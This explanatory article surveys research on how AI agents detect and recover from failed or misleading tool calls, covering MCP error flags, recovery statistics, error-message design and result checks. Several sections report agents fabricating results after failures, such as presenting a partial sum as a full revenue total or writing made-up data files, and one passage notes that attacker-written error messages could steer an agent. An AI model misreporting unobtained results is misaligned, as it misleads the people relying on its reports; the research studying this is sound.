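# Reliable tool use by AI agents in long tasks: checking results, recovering from failed calls and finishing the work

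## How an agent uses tools, and how a call can fail

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that search the web, query a database, read and write files or run commands. The model picks an action, gets the result, and picks again until it stops. A long task can take dozens or hundreds of these steps, and a tool may well fail during one of them. For example, a server may time out, the agent may be denied access to a file, or a query may return only half its rows without indicating that any are missing. Research on reliable tool use examines what the agent does after a failure and what it includes in its final answer.

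### The loop

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary program around it that runs the tool calls, returns the results, keeps the history and decides when to stop. The model cannot open a file itself, so it writes a request that the harness carries out.

Suppose a company asks an agent to total September's sales, convert the total to euros at the month-end rate and file a short report:

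1. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and accepted arguments.
2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it asks the file reader for the September sales file.
3. The harness runs the call and adds the tool result, the rows of the file, to the history.
4. The model asks a calculator tool for the sum and gets back 40,000 dollars.
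5. The model asks for a web page of exchange rates. The page puts the dollar at 0.90 euros on 30 September.
6. The model asks the file writer to save a report with the figure of 36,000 euros, and the file writer confirms.
7. The model writes a final answer with no tool call in it, and the harness ends the run. Nothing in this rule checks that the work is complete, and agents often stop early.

A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final answer or a cut-off. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces the pattern of reasoning, acting and observing to ReAct, a 2023 method, and finds that most agents are still built on this pattern.

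At each step the model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the next action as depending on the goal and on the trace, the record of all actions and results so far. So the model receives only the text that the file reader returned, not the sales file itself. If that text is wrong, it stays in the trace and can cause errors at any later step.

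Many tools reach the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* describes as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. A server offers tools, and a client on the harness's side lists and calls them. Under the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call contains a tool name and arguments, and the result contains content and a flag named `isError`. For example, if a flight-booking tool receives a departure date in the past, it sets the flag to true and returns a sentence explaining the problem. A tool can only flag the failures it detects.

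### Explicit or silent, transient or permanent

An explicit failure returns a visible error. A silent failure looks like a success but returns missing, stale or wrong data. Separately, a transient failure may clear if the agent repeats the same call, and a permanent one will not. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, cross these two distinctions in a benchmark called ToolMaze (they write "implicit" for silent). In the sales example the four combinations look like this:

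| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | The exchange-rate site returns "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable" | The operating system refuses access to the sales file with "permission denied" |
| **Silent** | The site serves last week's rates from a cache once, then the current ones | The file reader cuts the sales file off halfway, every time, with no notice |

A failure is explicit if the call's result shows the error, whether or not the agent notices it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that carries on as though a shell command had worked when it had failed for lack of permission. Still, agents notice explicit errors more often than silent failures, in 91.3% of trials compared with 58.8% in the tests reported in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026).

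The silent row covers several kinds of failure, some easier to catch than others. Some of the corrupted results in ToolMaze are obviously impossible, such as a negative stock count, or lack a required field. A sales file with half its rows missing is harder to catch, because the remaining rows are genuine. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists another kind, the silent no-op, in which a tool reports success without changing anything. In the example, the file writer would confirm that it had saved the report, but the report would not exist.

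It is harder to tell whether a fault will persist than the table suggests, because a single result does not always show it. Zhu and colleagues class timeouts, 503 errors and 429 errors ("too many requests") as transient, and 404 ("not found"), 410 ("gone") and 403 ("forbidden") as permanent. That is a sensible first guess, though a real server can return 503 for days. Tests also define "transient" differently. In ToolMaze, a transient fault affects only the first call, so one retry always clears it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), each retry succeeds with probability one half. An agent that retries exactly once would therefore clear every transient fault in ToolMaze but only half of them, on average, in the other test, even though it behaves the same way in both.

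### When the request is at fault

In all four cells of the table, the agent made a reasonable request and the fault was in the tool. Often, though, the request itself is wrong. Albayaydh and colleagues describe an earlier taxonomy, ToolScan, whose error types include wrong argument names, wrong argument types, wrong values and calls to functions that do not exist. Repeating an invalid request is pointless even when the tool works properly, so the agent has to correct it.

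MCP reports these mistakes in two ways. An unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a protocol error. A date in the wrong format produces a tool execution error, which comes back as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. The protocol's maintainers chose to treat invalid arguments as tool execution errors because, as Model Context Protocol's proposal *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors* argues, a model that receives the error in its context window can fix the call without human help. The specification lets the client decide whether to pass protocol errors to the model, so an agent that invents a tool name may not find out why the call failed.

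An agent can also make a valid request for the wrong thing. If it asks for August's sales when the task needs different data, the file reader returns August's sales correctly and no error appears. The outcome resembles a silent failure, but repairing the tool would not prevent it. Albayaydh and colleagues cite NoisyToolBench, a benchmark of ambiguous instructions, in which models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing argument instead of asking the user. Such a value can pass any format check.

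The harness can fail too. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned a public collection of failed runs and found that in 26 of the 58 runs of one multi-agent system, a model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written, and anyone who read only the answer would have blamed the model.

### Three ways for a faulted run to end

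Kaynar and colleagues sort the final answers from runs with a failed call into three categories. An answer is correct if it gives the right result, whether the agent got it by retrying or by a valid workaround. It is an honest failure if the agent reports that the data is unavailable or states no result. It is a fabrication if the agent states a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

In one example of a fabrication, a file read returned only half the rows of a revenue table. The agent added up those rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was $48,750. The answer counts as a fabrication, even though the agent invented no rows and added correctly, because it presented the figure as a total it had never obtained. A manager would have no reason to doubt it. If the agent had reported that "the file could not be read in full", someone would have checked.

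The researchers ran four agents through 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases, and made tools fail on purpose. Of the 2,100 runs, 45.6% ended in a correct result, 37.1% in honest failure and 17.3% in fabrication. The correct share slightly overstates how well the agents handled failed calls, because in 118 of the runs the agent never made the call that was due to fail. "Honest" is also a generous label for some of the failures, since that category includes runs that produced no answer at all. The sorting into three outcomes seems reliable, as two AI judges agreed on 94% of runs. They agreed on 67% when they had to name the agent's behaviour, such as a retry loop or drift from the goal.

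*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) treats the last two outcomes as a choice. When a tool fails, the agent either reports the failure or states a value it does not have. The paper audited nine production prompts, and none of them specified which to do.

### Why length matters

An error rate that is tolerable in a short task can make a long one likely to fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, then n steps all succeed with probability p^n. At p = 0.98, a hundred steps all succeed about 13% of the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that doubling the length of a task squares this probability. Two hundred steps therefore all succeed less than 2% of the time.

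This assumes that any error is fatal. Suppose instead that the agent repairs a share r of its errors. A step then ends well if it was right the first time, or if it was wrong and the agent fixed it, which gives a per-step rate of p + (1 − p)r. With p still at 0.98:

| Share of errors repaired | Per-step rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 82% | 13% | under 0.01% |
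| Half | 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 0.998 | 98% | 82% | 37% |

Over ten steps the three agents look fairly similar, so a short test can miss most of the difference. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s, and get ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 0.5, that is 35 steps at p = 0.98 and 69 at p = 0.99, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage.

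Duan and colleagues measured r using 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. They marked 1,403 errors and found that the agents had repaired 725 of them without outside help. Agents repaired 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The desktop share ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are only a rough guide to failed tool calls because they cover errors of every kind, including wrong clicks. At p = 0.98, the formula would give about 40% over a hundred steps with the desktop share and 26% with the web share.

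Repairing only some errors did not raise the completion rate in these runs. Agents finished 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Correcting errors at every step, before they spread, can raise r. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does this by splitting a task into the smallest possible subtasks, correcting errors within each and discarding outputs whose form suggests a mistake.

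Real errors are not independent, though. If some tasks are too hard for an agent, its errors concentrate in those runs, and its other runs finish without errors more often than p^n predicts. If the error rate climbs during a run, long runs succeed less often than predicted. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models, whose average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most of the models, the drop was steeper than independent errors would produce. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to persist in early mistakes. But success then levelled off, at 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, which looks more like errors concentrating in the hard tasks.

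Sinha and colleagues tested the climbing error rate on a task that required no planning and no outside information. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and reply with only the total, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that share would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

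Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier replies to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, which suggests that the length of the text was a cause. Accuracy dropped further when the history contained more errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when it can see its earlier ones. Much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

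In the formula, self-conditioning mostly lowers r, the chance of getting back on track. A run with an unrepaired error has already failed, so further errors don't change its outcome.

Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier reply was wrong. Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. GPT-5 handled 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy or better and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432, while large models answering directly managed no more than six. These models are from 2025, so the exact numbers will have gone out of date faster than the mechanism.

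Keeping a running sum is also very different from filing a sales report, and the dictionary in this test never returned a wrong number. But the researchers manually reviewed failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks, and judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. They treat these as rough estimates because whether a given step was correct is often a matter of opinion in such tasks.

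## What a tool should tell the model when it fails

An agent can repair a failed call only if it finds out that the call failed and what would fix it. The model cannot look inside the tool, so it depends on the tool result for both. A usable result contains:

- a flag that marks the call as a success or a failure
- the kind of error, such as an expired login or a rate limit (a cap on how often a caller may use a service)
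- whether it is safe to repeat the call: reading a file twice does no harm, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice
- what to change, such as the date format the tool accepts
- how many records matched the request, and how many the tool returned
- whether the tool cut anything off or left anything unsearched

The counts and cut-offs belong in successful results too, because a silent failure looks like a success.

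### One failed query, four results

Suppose the agent in the sales example needs to subtract September's refunds from its total. It queries a database, and the connection drops before the query runs. Depending on how someone programmed the tool, the model might receive any of these:

| Tool result | What the model can infer |
|---|---|
| An empty string | Almost nothing. There may be no refunds, the query may have failed, or the output may have got lost. |
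| An empty list, `[]` | The tool produced a list with no rows in it. There may be no refunds, but some tools also return an empty list after an error. |
| An empty list with `complete: true, total: 0` | The search covered everything and there were no refunds. This is a reasonable inference, and it is wrong. |
| `isError: true`, with the text "Connection lost before the query ran. No rows read. Safe to repeat." | The number of refunds is unknown, and the agent should run the query again. |

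The result with `complete: true` is the most harmful of the four here because it gives the agent good reason to report a false zero. It would have been the best if the query had run and found no refunds. These fields help only if the tool sets them based on what the database did, not from default values.

An empty list can also mean that the tool does not support the filter in the request. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of public web services used as agent tools, points out that no HTTP status code distinguishes this case from a search with no matches. It recommends that services make the distinction themselves.

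The status flag strongly affects what models report. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that could not answer the question. When the status was "error", the model never made up a value or gave a false reason for not having one. When the status was "ok", it did one or the other in 8.1% of cases with an empty result and in 45.3% with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. But a clear error does not always prevent fabrication. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents fabricated in 16.0% of runs after an explicit denial, compared with 35.2% after misleading partial data.

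### Error flags and framework defaults

Anthropic's interface to its Claude models has a flag, `is_error`, that resembles MCP's `isError`. The client sets `is_error` on the tool result it sends to the model, whereas the server sets `isError` in MCP.

MCP uses its error flag only for tool execution errors, which clients should pass to the model under the MCP specification. Protocol errors, such as the response to an unknown tool name, come back without a tool result, and clients may withhold them from the model. *Errors*, part of the documentation for MCP's official TypeScript toolkit, goes further and tells developers that the model never sees a protocol error. It advises them to return a flagged result for any failure the model could recover from.

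When a tool's code throws an exception, that toolkit automatically returns a flagged result with the exception's message as its text, so the quality of the text depends on the programmer. In one of the documentation's examples, a request for a note called "drafts" returns `No note with id "drafts". Known ids: welcome`, so the model can try again with an ID that exists. In another, the text is only `Cannot delete "drafts": no such note`.

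*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) surveyed the error handling built into agent frameworks as of October 2026. The OpenAI Agents SDK turns an exception into a message to the model, which by default begins "An error occurred while running the tool". Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and guides the model in reflecting on the error. LangChain offers add-on components for tool errors and retries, and Claude Code lets developers attach a script that adds context after a failed call. The survey found no controlled evaluation of any of these handlers.

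### What MCP servers report in practice

*Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) tested how much ordinary software could learn about a failure from typed fields (flags and error codes with a fixed format), without interpreting any prose. Mehan caused 21 harmless failures on ten MCP servers, mostly by calling tools that did not exist or sending arguments of the wrong type.

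The typed fields identified 18 of the 21 results as failures. The other three described an error in their text but had no error flag. In eight cases an error code also showed that the request needed repair, but the same code covered both unknown tools and invalid arguments. No typed field gave the specific cause, the part to fix, a corrected request or whether repeating the call was safe. The text gave a cause in 19 cases and the part to fix in 18, but it also never indicated whether repeating the call was safe.

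The sample was small, and one person coded it. It also left out timeouts, rate limits and half-finished operations, where it matters most whether repeating a call is safe. Still, part of the gap comes from MCP itself, since the July 2026 version has no standard field for any of the missing items. A model can often work from the error text, but a harness that retries calls automatically would have to interpret each server's wording. HTTP, by contrast, has a standard header for how long to wait before retrying.

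Naming the kind of error may not be enough for a weak model. Mehan asked two small models to choose a response to each failure, and repeated the test five times. Llama 3.2 chose correctly 42 times out of 105 without a code for the cause, and 39 times with one. When the message included a sentence recommending an action, Llama got all 105 right. That mostly shows that the model followed the instruction, which helps only if the instruction suits the agent.

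### Next steps the agent can take

Tools often don't tell the model what it can do next. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Nearly all gave the cause, and 949 also suggested a next step. For credential errors, 62 of the 67 suggested steps were to run a terminal command, change a configuration file or visit a web page. A human developer can do all of these, but many agents can only call the server's tools.

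To measure the effect, Xu and Wu replayed tasks from a public tool-calling benchmark, made one call fail and varied the error text. Five OpenAI models then continued from the same point. The table gives the average share of runs in which they recovered:

| Error text | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
| The cause only | 82% | 5% |
| The cause and a step written for developers (a terminal command, or "Wait before retrying.") | 45% | 6% |
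| The cause and the tool to call next | 84% | 88% |

When a login expired, the agents still had a login tool and the credentials they had used earlier, but many gave up if the error message suggested a terminal command. GPT-6 Astra, the largest model of the newest generation tested, recovered in 75% of runs when the message gave only the cause. When the message also suggested the command, it recovered in 6% and usually left the repair to the user. GPT-5.5's recovery rate fell by only 18 percentage points. Xu and Wu link this difference to statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their newest models give more weight to written instructions.

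In the rate-limit test, agents did much better when the tool returned the vague message "Operation failed." than when it gave the true cause. They mostly stopped when told of a rate limit, whereas the vague message didn't discourage them from retrying. The test favours retrying, though, because the repeated call always succeeded at once. With a real rate limit, an agent that has no way to wait might be right to stop.

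The wording of the error message hardly mattered when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as "40 gallons" where the tool needed a number. The recovery rate stayed within four points of the rate for "Operation failed.", presumably because the model could see the mistake by looking at its call. But if a database accepts only certain category codes, the model can't work them out from the rejected call. *SilentProbe* found that agents guess when the error message doesn't list the accepted values, so it recommends listing them.

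Agent developers usually cannot rewrite other people's servers. Xu and Wu tested a workaround in which a small model deleted the suggested step from the error message before the agent read it. After an expired login, this raised recovery from 45% to 82%. The workaround suits rate limits less well, because deleting a step that names the call to repeat would leave only the cause, and agents given only the cause recovered in 5% of runs.

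### Counts, limits and cut-offs

A tool call can succeed and still mislead the agent. Suppose an agent looks up a customer named Kim to issue a refund, and the tool returns only the first match. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) explains that the agent sees one record whether there is one Kim or two. The tool could show the difference by returning every match, or one match with the total number of matches. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) argues that no model can supply a fact the tool left out, so using a better model would not help.

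In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. One search tool reported "Found 20 document(s)" for the year 1920, although 4,772 documents matched. The tool fetched at most 20 documents, and its message didn't indicate this limit.

Jeffries then gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same tool results in two wordings, one misleading and one that filled in the missing facts. The table shows how often their answers contained a false or unsupported claim:

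| What the misleading wording left out | Misleading wording | Full wording |
|---|---|---|
| The tool had searched only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| More documents matched than the tool returned | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Better wording barely helped agents tell the two kinds of ID apart. The archive numbered its documents and its page scans separately, and almost every document number was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item. Agents kept presenting document numbers as scan numbers even when the text labelled the numbers. Jeffries concludes that code has to enforce the distinction, for example by rejecting an ID of the wrong type.

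The missing facts also misled models that Jeffries used to check answers. For the three problems that better wording fixed, the checkers accepted false answers in all 90 checks when they saw the misleading tool text, but rejected the same answers in all 90 checks when they saw the full text.

Jeffries chose these cases because the tools were known to mislead, so the rates of false claims do not measure how common the problem is. The agents also could not make another call. Some of the full wordings included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the added facts may not explain all of the improvement.

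### Receipts for suspicious results

A tool cannot report an error it does not detect, such as a negative price in its own output. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes separate software that checks each result and attaches a warning, called a receipt, when it finds a problem. The software first learns from fault-free runs which properties always hold, such as a price being above zero. If a later result breaks one of these rules, the software leaves the result unchanged and adds a receipt with the broken rule and a list of tools that might get the data. The agent then decides what to do.

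In a test of four DeepSeek and Qwen models on 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent failures, receipts raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. After a receipt, the agent switched to one of the substitute tools listed in it about half the time and retried the same tool 14% of the time.

The list of tools seems to account for the gain. When the researchers removed it in a follow-up test, agents did no better than with no receipt. Putting it back added 11.4 points. More detail about the fault made no measurable difference, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. This fits Xu and Wu's finding that agents recover best when the message names a tool they can call.

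Receipts helped mainly when the fault would otherwise have stopped the agent from finishing. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, agents completed 25 of 32 tasks with or without them. False alarms were rare on fault-free ToolMaze tasks, but ten tasks ended differently when agents had receipts, five newly completed and five newly failed. The software missed over half of a set of faults modelled on real incidents, especially wrong information inside plausible text.

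### Where the error appears in the conversation

The same error message can have different effects depending on where the model reads it. Woo and colleagues tested this in three studies, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Normally an error appears only in the tool result. The researchers restated it as a note in a user message, which usually contains a person's instructions. In some versions they added a sentence telling the model to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user.

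They first deleted the failed exchange (the call and its result) and added the note to the user's earlier message. When the error stayed in the tool result without guidance, five of the first six models retried the call after a temporary error at most 37% of the time. With the note, all six retried at least 95% of the time. But the note alone also made two models keep calling tools after errors they could not fix. Qwen2.5-7B went from always stopping after such errors to stopping only 30% of the time. Adding the guidance brought this back to 100%.

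With the failed exchange deleted, Llama-3.1-8B still made another call after all 60 of the errors it could not fix, and in 55 cases it kept calling the same tool until the turn limit. Even the sentence "Do not call any tool again." had no effect. The model did stop when enough failed exchanges remained in its history, in 41 of 60 cases with two and in 58 with three. Deleting the exchanges removed this evidence of failure. Keeping one failed exchange and adding a new user message after it also worked, in 59 of 60 cases.

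The researchers tested this arrangement on all 13 models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly 95% of the time when they left the error alone, 2% when they deleted the exchange, and 100% when they kept the exchange and put the note in a new user message. Llama-3.1-8B needed both the failed exchange and the new message, and never stopped when it received the new message without the exchange.

For most other models, keeping the exchange made little difference. Averaged over all error types, keeping it and adding a new message beat deleting it by 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. Almost all of this advantage came from the two Llama models, and Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse when the exchange was kept. The researchers also tested one model from each size group at points taken from real coding sessions, and the advantage was clear only for the larger model.

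Finally, the researchers built the arrangement into an inference engine, the program that runs the model. The engine looked for error flags and familiar error texts, guessed the kind of error and added the matching note. This raised the ToolMaze pass rate after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Some of those passes are less impressive, because after a permanent fault ToolMaze only requires the agent to stop.

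Scores on Kraishan's Loud/Quiet benchmark did not measurably improve, changing by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. The benchmark scores the final state of a multi-turn task, so correcting one step may not change the outcome. The engine also gave no guidance when a tool was missing, which is one of the three explicit errors in the test.

A client with access to the exact kind of each fault did better still on ToolMaze, beating the engine by 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones, even though it put the guidance inside the tool result, which had generally worked less well. The engine probably did worse because it often failed to identify the error. It gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. If tools reported the kind of error, the engine would not have to infer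 it.

The notes also reduced fabrication in a small test with a coding agent. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with notes. Without notes, it reported the problem in seven of 12 runs (four of six with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B), and in five of the 12 it wrote a results file with made-up data.

Moving errors into user messages is a security risk because a model may give this text more authority than text in a tool result. An attacker who controls an error message could use it to give the agent instructions. Advice to retry is also unsafe for some tools. For example, a payment may have gone through even if the call timed out, and the engine cannot check. Woo and colleagues did not measure such side effects, but they recommend limiting retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

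## Checking a tool result before relying on it

The harness or the model has to catch the errors that a tool doesn't report. Five checks cover most cases. They run from cheapest to most expensive, and a result that fails one doesn't need the next:

1. Does the result parse? Code can find out by trying to read it in the expected format, such as JSON.
2. Are the required fields there, and is each of the right type? A price should be a number, not the word "unavailable". Code can check this against the tool's schema, a description of its fields and their types.
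3. Does the result answer the request? It may describe another customer, last month's figures, or pounds instead of kilograms. Code can compare any detail that the result repeats from the request, such as a flight number. The model has to judge matches of meaning, such as whether an article is about the right merger.
4. Is the value possible? Code can enforce fixed limits, such as a percentage no higher than 100. The model has to step in when the limit depends on something it read earlier in the task.
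5. Does a second source or a recomputation agree? This usually takes at least one more call. Code can make that call if the programmer knew in advance which one to make. Otherwise the model has to find one.

### A worked example: negative stock

Suppose an agent has to decide whether a shop can fill an order for 15 boxes of paper from its Leeds warehouse. The stock tool returns:

`{"item": "paper-A4", "warehouse": "Leeds", "as_of": "2026-09-30", "unit": "boxes", "stock": -12}`

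A tool result can be well formed and match the request but still contain an impossible value. For example, a stock lookup might return −12 boxes in a result that parses, has every field, gives the stock as a whole number, and matches the requested item, warehouse, date and unit. A warehouse can't hold −12 boxes, and the check `stock >= 0` catches the error. The check has to suit the tool, though. Some stock systems let the count drop below zero to record orders they can't fill yet, so −12 would be valid there.

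The agent shouldn't just drop the minus sign, because the number might have come from another field. It can recompute the stock from the warehouse's records instead. If the month began with 30 boxes, 50 came in and 68 went out, then 12 remain and the order has to wait.

If the tool had returned 21, the first four checks would pass, and the agent would promise the order unless the recomputation revealed the mistake.

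A stale value can be just as hard to spot. If the result had no `as_of` field, last week's count would look exactly like today's. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of silent errors in shopping agents, leaves out stale values because the agent would have no evidence that they were old.

### Malformed results and malformed calls

Malformed data is the easiest kind of bad result for code to catch, but models sometimes overlook it. When Kaynar and colleagues made tools return malformed output, 16.4% of runs ended in fabrication. It is safer for the harness to mark such a result as failed than to rely on the model to notice the problem.

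The tool call can also be malformed, even when the model wrote it correctly. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug in a gateway, a program that relays requests between an application and several model providers. Models often send their output in small chunks, and each chunk of a tool call has an index that shows which call it belongs to. The gateway gave every call the index 0, so if a model asked to read two files in one turn, the receiving program joined the two requests into `{"path": "a.rs"}{"path": "b.rs"}`, which is not valid JSON.

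The program saved this text in the conversation history, and the error appeared only on the next turn, when the program sent the history back. Developers first looked for a network fault. Parsing every call before saving it would have exposed the error a turn earlier, and keeping the raw chunks would have shown that the model had not caused it. The gateway's maintainers have since fixed the bug.

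Another entry in Pandey and Singh's catalogue comes from their own test software, which mixed up the histories of conversations running at the same time. Every request still returned a success code, and checking individual tool results would not have found the problem. The catalogue has only five entries, so it can't show how common such bugs are. *Failure Atlas* is about the software around the model, but *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) similarly says that the cause of a tool failure may lie anywhere in the chain from agent to tool, so the whole chain needs examining.

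### What code can catch

A schema alone is a weak check on a tool result. Panthi and Abdelfattah first built a checker that used only schemas, and it caught 55% of silent faults and wrongly flagged 18% of good results. The learned rules behind their receipts caught 79.6% and wrongly flagged 1.39%. These rules check, for example, whether a result repeats the flight number in the call, whether a currency field holds an allowed value, and whether a cart's subtotal is consistent with the number of items.

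These rules work best on structured values. In a test modelled on real incidents, they caught 25 of the 30 faults that broke a rule about a structured value, but only 6 of the 27 that corrupted information inside plausible text.

They also do little to catch a plausible number returned for the wrong query. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a service, by sending queries with plausible but wrong filter names. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the unfiltered query, with a success code and no warning. The largest of these counts was 691 times too high. An eleventh API had another silent fault, such as returning fewer records per page than requested.

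The easiest remedy is to compare the filter names in the request with the API's published list before sending it. In the study, agents given slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. The name check reduced that to 21.0% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%. The check can't help when the filter is part of a free-text query, because there is no separate name to compare. It also misses a badly formatted date under a valid name.

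A second check tests the count. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 liver samples and an agent queries its API for the number that came from women. The harness then requests the number of liver samples that did not come from women and the total number of liver samples. If the API works, the first two counts add up to the total, for example 70 + 50 = 120. If it ignores the filter for sex, all three counts are 120, so the first two add up to 240 instead of 120.

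Some faults pass this test. If a search for "art" also matches "artery", it does so in every query, and the counts still add up. The test also assumes that each record either meets the condition or doesn't, so samples with no recorded sex would make it fail.

### Whether models notice wrong values

When code has no rule for catching a bad tool result, the model has to notice it. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the models' best results without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it.

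When the models wrote out their reasoning, a sentence warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. But when the task was only to accept or reject the calculator's output, warnings also led the smaller models to reject many correct results.

The easiest errors for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to spot were wrong signs, while for GPT-3.5 and Command-R they were numbers of the wrong size. All four models caught far fewer errors when the right answer was above a million. A rule in code applies the same test whichever model is used and however large the answer is.

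Kraishan tested whether agents notice faults during a task without being asked to judge a result. The study used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated systems such as a file store, a trading account and a car. Each trial had either no fault or one of four: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter that made the call fail, or a silent corruption. The corruption kept the result's form but changed its content, for instance by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.

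Six models ran 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded 226 in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool. An AI judge read one call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge wasn't told whether there had been a fault. It agreed with a human on 85.9% of the trials that both judged.

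| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated the three explicit errors as problems in 91.3% of trials and silent corruption as a problem in 58.8%. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent catches would have happened anyway. If an agent that misses a fault still reports a problem 26.8% of the time, then agents noticed about 44% of the silent corruptions and 88% of the explicit errors. This correction is rough, but it shows why detection rates should be compared with a fault-free baseline.

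Some of the corrupted values were impossible in context, such as a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity. Code could catch that error if it were given the capacity.

The last column of the table needs a baseline too. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the simulated system ended in exactly the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Because models vary from run to run, even two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with silent corruption matched about six times in ten, which is not clearly different from that baseline. Only the missing tool made a clear difference. Silent corruption can still do harm, because this measure ignores what the agent tells the user. If an agent reads a wrong fuel level and reports it, the simulated car still ends in the correct state and the run can count as recovered.

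The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an instruct model (one that answers directly) from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the instruct models but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two kinds recovered about equally often. The gap in noticing was widest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and for DeepSeek it was small enough to be due to chance. The judge saw only what the agent wrote next, so it counted a fault as missed if a reasoning model noticed it but didn't mention it. With only three pairs, the result may not hold for other reasoning models.

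Kraishan also tried instructing the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. This made no measurable difference, with detection of silent corruption going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues' warning may have worked better because their models had only a single output to judge, while Kraishan's agents were also carrying out a plan.

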